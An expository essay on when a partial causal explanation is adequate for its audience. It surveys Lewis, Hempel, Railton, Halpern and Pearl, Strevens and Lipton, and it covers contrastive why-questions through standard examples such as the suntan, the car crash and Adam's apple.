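# When a partial causal explanation is enough for its audience

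## Causes, why-questions and what the questioner already knows

A causal explanation answers a question about why an event happened by giving information about what caused it. Every such explanation leaves out most of the causes, and philosophers, later joined by computer scientists and psychologists, have tried to work out when the part that remains is enough. In one stock example, Ruth and Tom each ask why Victoria is tanned and are told that she was in the Canary Islands. The reply satisfies Ruth, who did not know that Victoria had been away. Tom had driven Victoria to the airport and already knew where she had been, so he learns nothing new and is still puzzled about the tan.

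The reply is true in both cases and omits the same things, including the weather on the islands and the way skin reacts to sunlight. Ruth doesn't need those details, and a few more details about the trip would not obviously help Tom. So we can't tell whether a shortened explanation is enough by counting its causes. We also need to know which causes an explainer can leave out for a particular listener. This matters wherever people have to rely on someone else's account of a cause. For example, a court relies on a crash investigator's report, and an auditor relies on a developer's claim about what inside an AI model produced its behaviour.

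In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008) take the suntan example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, along with a case in which someone asks why a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If the questioner knows that Johansson worked for years in asbestos manufacturing but not that asbestos is dangerous, a good explanation can leave out his job and tell her only about the connection between asbestos fibres and lung cancer. If she already knows about that connection but not where he worked, a good explanation can leave out the medicine and tell her only about his job.

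### The causal history of an event

In philosophy, the *explanandum* is the thing an explanation is meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper began the modern discussion, used the word for a sentence describing the phenomenon. Here it means the fact or event itself. The entry's model case of explaining why something happened is a police account that attributes a traffic accident to the driver's drinking and ice on the road. Those two causes are enough for many purposes.

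In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash with many causes, including an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. These act jointly, and without any one of them the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less probable. Each has causes of its own, which are also causes of the crash. The driver's recklessness, for example, goes back to his childhood and led to both the drinking and the bald tyre, so the causal chains fork as well as converge. The chains also have no fixed number of links. Between the blind corner and the impact came a swerve, then a skid, then a drunken attempt at braking that made matters worse, and because the process was continuous, there were further stages between any two of these.

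Lewis calls the whole structure the *causal history* of the event. It consists of the event, everything the event depends on, directly or step by step, and the relations of causal dependence that link them. Much of it would never come up in conversation. The causal history of the crash includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis thought the only open question about such histories was whether they are "infinite or merely enormous".

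In principle, a single true proposition contains everything there is to say about how the crash came about, and Lewis was willing to call it the whole explanation. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know so much, let alone tell someone else, and he allowed that some explanatory information might have no finite expression in any language we could use. Every explanation people actually give is therefore a selection. If one person says the bald tyre was the cause of the crash, another says it was the drink and a third says it was the driver's bad upbringing, Lewis thought all three could accept the same causal history, which includes all of these factors. They disagree about which part matters most for a particular inquiry, such as finding something to repair or someone to blame.

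Saying that an explanation leaves something out therefore counts as an objection only when the objector can identify what is missing and say why this listener needed it.

### The act of explaining and the information conveyed

The word "explanation" can mean either an act that one person performs for another or a body of information. Lewis distinguished the two with a test borrowed from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. We mean the act when we ask how long an explanation took, who gave it and for whose benefit. We can also ask whether anyone knows an explanation or who thought of it first, and then we mean the information, which is a proposition about the causal history of the explanandum. That proposition may be true even if nobody has ever conveyed it to anyone.

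Ruth and Tom received the same information, but the act of explaining succeeded only with Ruth. Lewis lists ways in which an act of explaining can go wrong. Some concern the information itself, which may be false or very limited, but several concern only its fit with the recipient. The recipient may already know it, as Tom did. It may cover parts of the causal history that don't interest him, in which case more true information about those parts won't help. The explainer may also give him more than he can absorb, or leave one of his mistaken beliefs uncorrected. Lewis remarks that the same list would serve just as well for judging how someone had described Melbourne's rail and tram network. In his view, the rules for suiting an explanation to its audience are the same as those for informing people about any large and complicated structure.

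Other philosophers gave the listener a larger role. Peter Achinstein, whose theory the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* summarises, defined explaining as trying to produce understanding in another person by answering a question. He would not count "186,000 miles per second" as an explanation of how fast light travels, because the figure alone is just an incomprehensibly large number. The entry suggests a better answer, that light could travel seven and a half times around the Earth in one second. Both answers carry much the same information about the speed, but the second is easier for a listener to make sense of. An explainer who considers only the content of her answer may therefore misjudge whether the listener understands it.

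Bas van Fraassen described explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and said earlier accounts failed because they looked for a relation between theory and fact alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* cautions that part of this claim is uncontroversial. An explanation that draws on general relativity may be highly illuminating to a trained physicist and unintelligible to a layperson, and Hempel accepted this even though he wanted a theory of explanation that made no reference to audiences. The two camps disagree about whether facts about the audience help determine what explains what.

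### Causal models and interventions

Writing down what depends on what makes it easier to say exactly which omissions matter. Halpern and Pearl do this with a *causal model*, a set of variables together with equations that specify how the value of each variable depends on the values of others. Their running example, a forest fire with two arsonists, needs only three variables. M₁ is 1 if the first arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if he does not; M₂ does the same for the second arsonist; F is 1 if the forest burns down and 0 if it does not. The arsonists' motives and states of mind also play a part, but they are set outside the model. Halpern and Pearl call a full setting of such outside factors a *context*.

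The forest may be of two kinds, and the equation for F captures the difference:

- In a very dry forest either match is enough, so F = 1 if M₁ = 1 or M₂ = 1.
- In a damper forest a single match dies out, so F = 1 only if M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 1.

An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. If a ranger grabs the first arsonist's wrist, M₁ = 0 replaces the equation for M₁ in the model, and the other equations stay the same. In the dry forest F then equals M₂, so the trees still burn if the second arsonist drops his match. In the damper forest F is 0 whatever the second arsonist does. Intervening on F does not change its causes. If a rainstorm forces F to 0, both men have still dropped their matches. Because of this asymmetry, Halpern and Pearl can say that the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. Theories built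 on logical implication or correlation have trouble making that distinction.

What an explainer may omit also depends on the equations, which describe how the causes combine. Suppose the questioner knows which kind of forest it was but not who or what started the fire. In the dry forest, naming one arsonist explains the fire. In the damper forest, where the fire needed two arsonists, Halpern and Pearl observe that the same answer would only prompt the questioner to look for the accomplice.

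### What the questioner considers possible

The other ingredient is a description of what the questioner knows. Halpern and Pearl define a *situation* as a causal model plus a context, which together determine how things depend on one another and what happened. A person's *epistemic state* is the set of situations she considers possible, often with a probability on each. The set shrinks as she learns more. Because a situation includes the model's equations, an epistemic state can represent ignorance of how the world works as well as ignorance of particular facts. The questioner who knew where Johansson worked, but not what asbestos does, had the relevant facts but still considered more than one causal model possible.

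Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, work this out for a version of the suntan example with a work trip to Rome in place of the holiday. Applied to Victoria, their model makes her tanned if she went to the islands and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. The trip, the sun and the salon can combine in eight ways, five of which produce a tan. Ruth sees the tan and knows how people get one, but nothing else, so she considers all five possible. Tom also knows about the trip, which leaves him with three.

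| Trip to the islands | Sun on the islands | Tanning salon | Possible for Ruth | Possible for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The fact that Victoria was in the islands rules out the top two rows for Ruth and none for Tom. Harding and colleagues read a reply that begins with "because" as the stronger statement that the trip was a cause of the tan. (They count the trip as a cause even where the salon alone would have been enough.) On that reading only the bottom two rows remain, since the trip could not have caused the tan without sun, and both Ruth and Tom can infer that the weather was good. Tom learns nothing from the reply only if he takes it as a report of where Victoria was, or if he also knew about the sunshine already. A third friend who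 knew that it had rained on the islands all week would have no use for the reply, because in no situation that he considers possible did the trip cause the tan.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a fact can explain something relative to a person's epistemic state only if the person did not already know it. Some people therefore need no explanation. If the two arsonists are the only possible source of fire and the forest is so damp that it takes both their matches to burn, anyone who knows this and sees the smoke knows that both men dropped their matches. Halpern and Pearl admit that their condition fits poorly with ordinary speech, in which people say "that explains it" about a fact they have just learned. They reply that the fact explains the event relative to what the person knew just before learning it. Harding and colleagues reject the condition as a fixed part of the definition.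 They think the preference for unknown information follows from the more general principle that a cooperative speaker tries to say what will be useful to her listener.

### A working definition of adequacy

For these writers, whether an explanation is adequate depends on three things. The first is the questioner's prior knowledge, which determines what would be news to her and which gaps she can fill for herself. The second is the contrast the question draws, since "why is Victoria tanned when her sister is pale?" may call for a different cause from "why is Victoria tanned now when she was pale in May?". The third is the purpose of the answer. In Achinstein's example, a person asks why the power in the house has gone out and wants it back on, so an answer in terms of Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, would be out of place.

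This report combines these ideas in its own working definition. A causal explanation is *adequate for an audience* when, together with what the audience already knows, it answers the audience's question as fully as the audience's purpose requires. The definition depends heavily on the words "as fully as", which do not mark a sharp boundary. Lewis thought that why-questions allow only a fuzzy line between enough information and not enough.

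If Ruth was just curious, the reply about the Canary Islands is adequate for her. But it would not be adequate for Victoria's doctor if she had the same five situations in mind and wanted to know whether Victoria has been using tanning salons. The reply rules out all but the bottom two rows of the table, which differ on whether Victoria has used them. The doctor would therefore have to ask again, even though she knew as much as Ruth did and asked in the same words.

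## What makes a causal explanation partial

Partial explanations rule out some accounts of how an event came about and leave others open, as the reply about the Canary Islands did for Victoria's doctor.

Bradford Skow's encyclopedia article *Causal explanation* sets out Lewis's precise version of this idea. A *complete hypothesis* about an event lists some causes and adds that there were no others. A statement gives information about the event's causes if and only if it is incompatible with at least one complete hypothesis. An explanation is partial when it is true and rules out some, but not all, of the false complete hypotheses.

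Suppose that the only possible causes of Lewis's car crash were the ice, the bald tyre, the drink and a saboteur who had tampered with the brakes. Each either was or was not a cause, so there are sixteen complete hypotheses, and the true one includes everything except the saboteur. "The ice was a cause" rules out eight of the sixteen. "Nobody tampered with the brakes" also rules out eight, although it names no cause. "Something was wrong with the car, and that was a cause" rules out only the four hypotheses in which neither the tyre nor the brakes were a cause. All three statements are true and partial. A real causal history has far too many candidates to count like this, and a full account would also have to describe how they depend on one another.

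### What an explainer can leave out

People usually shorten an explanation by naming some causes and omitting others. An explainer who mentions the icy road, the bald tyre and the driver's drinking gives several conditions that held at about the same time and acted together, which Lewis calls a cross-section of the causal history. She leaves out earlier causes, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless, and later ones, such as the swerve and the skid. If she instead traces a single chain from the blind corner to the swerve, the skid and the impact, she supplies the intermediate links but omits joint conditions such as the bald tyre.

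Someone who cannot identify any particular cause may still be able to describe one abstractly. She might know that a process was biological and not merely chemical, or that it involved underdamped feedback, without knowing what did the damping. Lewis takes "we have lungs because they keep us alive" to mean that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs. Believers in evolution and believers in creation could both accept that.

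It is also possible to say only what was not a cause. In one of Lewis's examples, someone wants to know why a CIA man was present when "His Excellency" died, and learns that it was a coincidence. The answer names nothing that brought the man there. But it tells the questioner that no plot figured in the recent causal history, which may be exactly what he was worried about. (Lewis concedes that various ancient plots doubtless figure in the causal history of everything that happens now.)

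His other example is the doctor who explains that opium put a patient to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Since Molière this has been a byword for an empty explanation. Lewis agrees that it isn't very informative, but he points out that it rules out the hypothesis that opium merchants, knowing opium is inert but wanting to sell it as a sleeping drug, secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. If the doctor is right, the patient fell asleep at least partly because of something in the opium itself.

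How much an answer rules out can depend on what the listener already knows. Suppose a beam of light crosses a block of uneven glass, and someone explains why it passes through a certain point by saying that the point lies on the quickest path. Light cannot select its path in advance, so the answer seems to mention no cause. Lewis replies that a listener who has heard of the principle of least time will probably also know that the glass bends the beam at each point. She can therefore work out something about the pattern in the glass that guided the light. Someone without that background knowledge would learn nothing about the causes.

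Skow asks whether Lewis's test accepts too many statements as explanations. If someone breaks a window with a bat, "the window broke because there are no ghosts" passes, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped. A defender of Lewis can say that this statement is true and only sounds false because everybody already knows it. That defence fails for a radioactive atom whose decay had no cause. "It decayed because its decay was uncaused" may be news to the listener, and it rules out every hypothesis that lists a cause, yet it seems to amount to a denial that the decay has an explanation. Lewis would probably have accepted that it passes his test. He discusses a star that stops collapsing because no more collapsed state is physically possible, and he counts the fact that nothing stopped it as information about the causal history.

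James Woodward's theory, which Skow also describes, is stricter. It requires a causal explanation to include some information about the conditions under which the event would have been different. The remark about ghosts fails that test, but so can an ordinary answer. Suppose that accomplices were waiting to break the window at the same moment and in the same way if the man with the bat held back. "It broke because he hit it" is surely still an explanation, though it doesn't indicate how anyone could have saved the window. Lewis's low threshold seems better for deciding what counts as partial information, as long as nobody mistakes it for a test of adequacy.

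### Hempel, Railton and Lewis on the complete explanation

What a partial explanation falls short of depends on what a complete one would be. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), made completeness a matter of logic. His complete explanation is an argument with laws of nature and particular facts as its premises, from which a sentence describing the event follows deductively. (He allowed a corresponding form for statistical laws, where the premises make the event highly probable.)

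Hempel distinguishes several ways an explanation can be incomplete. If we say that a lump of butter melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan, we leave out laws and facts that everyone takes for granted and that anyone could restore to get the full argument. Hempel calls such an explanation *elliptic* and considers its incompleteness harmless. An *explanation sketch*, at the other extreme, is a general outline that needs much more work before anyone can test it properly.

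What Hempel calls a *partial explanation* falls between these, and is a narrower notion than Lewis's. His example comes from Freud, who found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes under the correct date in September. Freud had come back from holiday to find few patients, and one had written to say that she would arrive on 20 October. He concluded that the slip expressed a wish for that day to come sooner. Hempel grants, for the sake of argument, a law that people with a strong wish make slips that express it. The explanation is still partial, because the premises imply only that Freud would make some slip expressing the wish, not that he would write that date in that place.

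Hempel noticed that this relation is easy to satisfy. Suppose we can explain why a car was speeding, and the car is red. The explanation implies that the car was speeding or red, so formally it is a partial explanation of why the car is red. Hempel set such cases aside without offering a rule to exclude them.

Hempel's standard is logically strict, but it does not require an explanation to cover everything about an event. If someone heats and stretches a copper rod at the same time, then by this standard the heating alone completely explains why the rod lengthened, and so does the stretching alone. Explaining why it lengthened by a particular amount requires both. Nobody could completely explain every aspect of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, since these include the path of the lava, the fate of each victim and even the later literature about the disaster. We can ask only why some describable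 fact about the eruption holds. Hempel also does not require an explanation of each premise, a requirement that would lead to an infinite regress.

Hempel knew that this standard did not settle what would satisfy a particular person. For example, a man who was puzzled that his house grew cold whenever he watched television in winter needed to hear only that the set stood directly under the thermostat. Hempel says that such a listener may know how thermostats work and so see why the answer is right, or he may not know and still be satisfied. Deciding whether an explanation is elliptic or just a sketch also requires judging what the speaker left unsaid, and Hempel thought there were no unequivocal criteria for that.

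Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, agreed that science seeks laws but denied that every successful explanation must state or imply one. He measured actual explanations against an *ideal explanatory text*. For a caused event, this text would contain a law-based account of every link in the network of causes, a description of the mechanisms at every level, and derivations of the laws from theory. If time is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long. Railton did not expect anyone to write it. Scientists aim to be able, in principle, to fill in any part of it, and different specialists work on different parts.

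In Railton's account, a statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the ideal text's contents, so explanations lie on a continuum. The statement that a muon, a short-lived particle, decayed because it was unstable is near the bottom. It at least rules out an outside cause. The statement that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium is a little higher. An explanation of why one milkweed plant survived a dose of herbicide is higher still: the poison left it with a 5 per cent chance of living another 24 hours, and by chance it lived. Salmon writes in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that Hempel would not have counted this as an explanation, because it makes the survival improbable. Railton thought it enough to give the right probability and the laws behind it.

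Railton admitted he had no worked-out theory of the kind of information he was relying on. By his definition, even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long would be slightly explanatory, and he left such remarks at the very bottom of the continuum. He also defined the amount of information relative to a standard listener, who understands every term in the text but knows nothing of its structure or details. Real questioners usually know some of the text already and may not understand all the terms, so a statement's place on the continuum doesn't measure how much a given person would learn from it.

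Lewis's whole explanation is close to Railton's ideal text, except that Railton includes the laws and Lewis does not. Lewis objected to Hempel's treating one kind of argument as the right amount of explanatory information. Someone could deduce the crash from the laws of motion and the positions and speeds of the two cars a second earlier. That could be a complete explanation by Hempel's standard, but it would leave out the drink, the tyre and the reason the driver swerved.

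Hempel compared a vague causal statement to a note that mentions hidden treasure without giving its location. The note's owner has no treasure until he finds the whole hoard. In Lewis's version, a shipwreck has scattered the coins across the seabed. Each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may lie. Nobody will ever find them all, and how long to keep looking depends on how rich one wants to be. Lewis added that our ancestors seldom got the laws quite right, so by Hempel's standard they would have had hardly any explanatory knowledge, even though they knew a great deal about how things were caused.

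Some questions can be answered completely. "Professor Plum" may be all there is to say about who committed a murder. But someone who asks who Bob Hawke is, another of Lewis's examples, does not expect the definitive biography, and why-questions are always like this. Lewis writes of the answers anyone can feasibly give to them, "They're all partial, but some are more partial than others." Because these answers differ only in how partial they are, he could draw only a fuzzy line between enough and not enough.

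### Seven ways to explain badly

Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can go wrong. The table illustrates each with the car crash and adds where the fault lies.

| What goes wrong | Illustration from the crash | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The information is false | An investigator blames the brakes, which worked | Information |
| There is too little information, or it leaves very different possibilities open | "It was either the drink or attempted murder" | Information |
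| The explainer had no good reason to believe it | A bystander guesses that the driver was drunk and happens to be right | Explainer |
| The recipient already knows it | Someone tells the officer who breath-tested the driver that he had been drinking | Recipient |
| It isn't the sort of information the recipient most wants | A road engineer hears about the driver's childhood | Recipient |
| The recipient can't absorb it or doesn't believe it | A jury gets hundreds of pages of unsorted tyre measurements | Recipient |
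| It leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected | The family hear about the ice but still think the other car was on the wrong side | Recipient |

The division is not perfectly sharp. Whether a true statement is too weak depends, as Lewis says, on how we measure the possibilities it excludes. "Either the drink or attempted murder" is a poor answer for a prosecutor, but it may be good enough for an insurer who would refuse to pay in either case. The bystander's guess is different because it is true and may be just what the listener wanted to know. Her difficulty is in deciding whether to rely on it.

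Deleting statements from a true explanation cannot make it false, but it can leave too little, or remove the part the recipient wanted or a correction he needed. It can also help by removing detail the audience doesn't need, such as the tyre measurements given to the jury.

### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Lewis held that, other things being equal, it is better to give more explanatory information, provided it is correct, up to the whole explanation, which no one can ever give. Other things are often not equal, because a recipient can take in only so much, but on this view adding a true and relevant detail never makes the information itself worse.

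Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that a good causal explanation leaves out true causal details that affect how an event happened but not whether it happened. What remains is the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain or highly probable. A review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a two-factor account, in which a factor must have causally influenced the event and must then pass a further test of explanatory relevance.

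Suppose that any car with a tyre that bald would have crashed if it took that corner on ice at more than 50 miles an hour with another car approaching. The driver was doing 57. His exact speed affected where the broken glass landed but not whether there was a crash, so the explanation should give his speed only as "more than 50". It must still include the ice if the other factors alone would not make a crash at least highly probable.

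Leaving details out of a causal explanation can make it more informative about when such events happen, because a claim with fewer conditions covers more cases. "Any car that takes this corner on ice at more than 50 will crash" covers more cases than the same claim about red cars doing exactly 57. But the listener learns less about this particular crash, since she no longer knows the colour of the car or exactly how fast it was going.

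Strevens's account gives a reason for shortening explanations, but it also sets a minimum that they must meet. "The road was icy" falls below the minimum, because most drivers get round icy corners safely. It may still be adequate for a listener who knows about the tyre, the speed and the other car, just as Hempel's remark about the frying pan is adequate for anyone who knows about butter. But the minimum does not vary with the listener. Harding and colleagues cite Strevens as a clear example of a philosopher who treats background knowledge and interests as peripheral to explanation.

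The opposite view, that more detail is always better, comes up mostly in debates about *mechanistic explanation*, which accounts for what a system does by describing its parts and how they work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces part of the background of mechanistic explanation to Wesley Salmon's distinction between etiological explanation, which follows the causal history of an event, and constitutive explanation, which describes the internal mechanism that accounts for the event's nature. An etiological explanation would describe how the driver came to be drunk, while a constitutive one would describe how alcohol slows a nervous system.

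Carl Craver denies that every further detail about a mechanism improves a model of it, a view critics have attributed to philosophers who, like him, favour mechanistic explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that he accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy and that explainers often, perhaps always, omit details for legitimate pragmatic reasons. Craver and David Kaplan have also argued that a mechanistic explanation can be complete without including everything about the mechanism, because only details relevant to the phenomenon count towards completeness.

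For Craver and Kaplan, shortening an explanation makes it less complete only when it drops relevant detail, and the explainer may have a good practical reason for doing that. Strevens would agree that dropping irrelevant detail loses nothing, so the two sides are closer than the slogan "more details are better" suggests. Where they seem to disagree, they may be explaining different things. For example, the driver's exact speed may be irrelevant to why there was a crash at all, but highly relevant to why the crash killed someone rather than just denting a door. Hempel's copper rod example is ambiguous in the same way, because the thing to be explained could be that the rod lengthened or how much it lengthened.

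Craver and Kaplan deal with this by treating the phenomenon itself as a contrast. Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár, writing on the completeness of mechanistic explanation, think this reply needs modification. They worry that adding detail at ever lower levels might still count as an improvement, and that the mechanistic framework leaves it unclear how to determine which details are relevant to a given contrast.

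## How a contrast decides what may be left out

The idea that we explain contrasts applies well beyond mechanisms. A person who asks why something happened often wants to know why it happened rather than a particular alternative. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind.

The usual example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (Van Fraassen, 1980) made it part of a wider theory of explanations as answers to why-questions. The question can have several foils, or contrasting alternatives, and each calls for a different answer.

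| Question | What the questioner grants | An answer that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away? | Adam did something with the apple | He was hungry |
| Why did Adam eat the apple rather than the pear? | Adam ate a piece of fruit | Eve offered him the apple |
| Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat the apple? | Somebody ate the apple | Adam was hungry and Satan was not |

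These answers can be short because the questioner already accepts part of the explanation. Someone who explains why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away doesn't have to say how he got it. The same answer may fail when the foil changes. In one version of the story, from *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Adam is so hungry that he would have eaten the first edible thing Eve handed him. His hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back, but not why he ate it rather than the pear, which would have fed him just as well.

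### Lewis's rule and Lipton's Difference Condition

According to Lewis, someone answering "why P rather than Q?" should leave out anything in P's causal history that would also have been in Q's if Q had happened instead.

His example is his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington by saying that Monash University, which is in Melbourne, invited him. He also liked visiting places where he had friends, could talk philosophy and could ride trains, which was one of the causes of the trip. But it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so he leaves it out. He keeps the invitation because it presumably would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. If the question had been why he went to Melbourne rather than stayed at home, his liking for such places might have been a good answer.

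Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a gap in this rule. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis, and he could not have accepted both invitations. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it no longer explains why he chose Melbourne over Oxford.

The gap is wider when the fact and the foil are compatible, meaning both could have happened. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can develop. If both men had untreated syphilis, Smith's infection cannot explain why he got paresis and Jones did not. But Smith's infection still passes Lewis's test, because it would not have caused paresis in Jones. Most of the other causes of Smith's illness would pass for the same reason, so the test would exclude almost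 nothing.

Lipton shows that the rule becomes too strict if it compares kinds of cause, so that an invitation from Monash and an invitation from Oxford count as the same. Suppose Lewis only goes where he is invited, and only Monash invited him. Monash's invitation then explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. But if he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been a cause of that trip too, so the revised rule would wrongly exclude this explanation.

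Lipton's own rule, the *Difference Condition*, compares the fact with what actually happened instead of the foil. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q. Smith's syphilis therefore explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis. The invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him. Lipton modelled the rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator finds a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one relevant way.

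Lipton listed several gaps in the Difference Condition. It doesn't define a "corresponding" event. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that doesn't explain why he did not go to Oxford. The rule also works best when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with.

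In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober adds that one cause can explain both halves of a contrast. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, its bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails. So the Difference Condition can't be a requirement on every contrastive explanation, though it is a good guide when the question compares two people or places.

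### Two kinds of contrast

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that "rather than" has two uses. In the question about Adam and the pear, it introduces a contrast class, a set of possible outcomes of a single case, only one of which can happen. In the question about Smith and Jones, it introduces what he calls a *contrast of parallels*, which compares two cases that turned out differently. The questioner is really asking why Smith got paresis instead of staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it instead of getting it.

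Gijsbers distinguishes the two kinds of contrastive question by how often the explainer must apply the same generalisation. Suppose, as a simplification, that all people with untreated syphilis, and nobody else, get paresis. To explain why only one of Smith and Jones got paresis, we must apply this generalisation once to each man. But we need to apply "whoever writes the best essay wins" only once to explain why Jones rather than Smith won an essay competition, because Jones's win already accounts for Smith's loss.

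If Gijsbers is right, the paresis example doesn't count against Lewis's rule, which concerns alternatives to a single event, but the example of the two invitations still does. The kind of contrast also affects what an explainer can omit. She can leave Jones out if the question is why Smith fell ill rather than staying well, but if the question is why Smith fell ill and Jones didn't, she has to say something about Jones, unless the listener already knows that he never had syphilis.

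Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, developed an account in terms of probability. As Sober reports it, a factor X is relevant to the question "why E rather than A?" when

Pr(E | X and B and (E or A)) ≠ Pr(E | B and (E or A)).

B stands for background assumptions, and "E or A" means that exactly one of the two is true. We assume that one of the two outcomes happened and ask whether learning X changes the probability that it was E.

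Another of Lipton's examples shows how a contrast shortens an answer. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on, and he prefers contemporary plays. Suppose that, before learning his taste, we think there is an 80 per cent chance that he stayed at home and a 10 per cent chance that he went to each play. Once we know his taste, the chance that he stayed at home remains 80 per cent, but *Jumpers* rises to 16 per cent and *Candide* falls to 4. His taste therefore doesn't help explain why he went out. But given that he saw one of the two plays, it raises the probability that he saw *Jumpers* from 50 to 80 per cent. His reasons for going out don't affect that comparison, so he can omit them.

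Sober objects that passing this test is not enough to make X an explanation. The formula requires only that the probability change, and any factor that changes the probability of E also changes the probability of A. A free ticket to *Candide* would pass even though it made *Jumpers* less likely. Sober's own condition is that X must describe causes both of E's happening and of A's not happening, and must make E more probable than A.

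### The argument that a short answer is enough

A shorter explanation can even be more useful than a full one. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete explanation of the kind Hempel described, with all the laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. Many of those conditions also cause the car to run normally, and if he removed one he might only stop the engine. He would do better to ask why the car is smoking instead of running as usual, since the answer should point to what has gone wrong.

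We can set out the general case for short answers as follows:

1. "Why P rather than Q?" asks only for a causal difference between P and Q.
2. The cited cause is such a difference.
3. Causes that P and Q share are not part of what the questioner asked for.
4. So an answer that gives the cited cause and omits the shared ones is sufficient.

### Whether the foil changes the question

Temple (1988) argued in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question are equivalent. On this view, as Gijsbers describes it, "why P rather than Q?" means "why P, and why not Q?". Premise 1 would then be false, because the explainer would still have to explain P fully.

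Sober replies that when P rules out Q, "P and not Q" is equivalent to P, so every such foil would leave us with the same question. But different foils often need different answers. Someone may rob a bank rather than a sweet shop because the bank has more money, and rob it rather than a bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them.

Lipton argued that a contrast can also be easier to explain than the plain fact. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out. John Carroll, who defended a view like Temple's, replied that the preference does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, answers with a more extreme case. Suppose you see someone repeatedly sticking a knife into his hand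 and ask why, and he says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. That might explain why he is using the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is sticking a knife into his hand.

A defender of Temple can fall back on Hitchcock's position that a contrastive question is a plain question plus permission to assume "P or Q". Gijsbers thinks the two sides would then disagree about little except how to use the word "explanation", since both can treat a contrastive explanation as part of a fuller one. Premise 1 still holds under this compromise, because the permission is what shortens the answer, whatever we call the question.

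When a questioner hasn't stated the foil (the alternative they have in mind), the explainer may not know what to leave out. When a priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said it was because that was where the money was. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who used this example, pointed out that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. Sutton could omit his reasons for becoming a criminal from an answer to the first question, but they were what the priest was asking about.

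The foil may also rest on a mistake. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than the pear?" suggests that he would not have eaten both. Gijsbers says that if Adam had planned to eat both and started with the apple because it was nearer, a correct answer must begin by correcting that assumption. If Jones turns out to have paresis as well, nobody can explain why Smith rather than Jones has it.

Van Fraassen's discussion of questions in general shows why an explainer should check the questioner's assumptions for mistakes. Suppose a man asks a woman whether she wore her black hat or her white hat yesterday, and she replies that she didn't wear the white one. If he assumes that she wore at least one, he can infer that she wore the black hat, and the reply is complete for him. But if she wore neither, her reply is true and still leaves him with a false belief. A short answer to a contrastive question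 relies on the questioner's assumptions in the same way.

### When there is no difference to cite

Premise 2 rules out many true answers. "Kate wrote a good essay" does not explain why Kate rather than Frank won a prize if Frank wrote a good one too. For her essay to explain why she won and he didn't, it must have been better than his.

With chance events, there may be no difference to find. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, describes Lewis's dilemma. If the world is full of chance, it seems we must either give up many of our ordinary explanations or change our idea of what chance is. Lewis responded by separating plain questions from contrastive ones. We can answer a plain "why?" about a chance event by giving information about its causal history. But that history would have been exactly the same if the chance process had produced the other outcome. Lewis concluded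 that we can never explain why a chance process led to one outcome rather than another, however probable either was.

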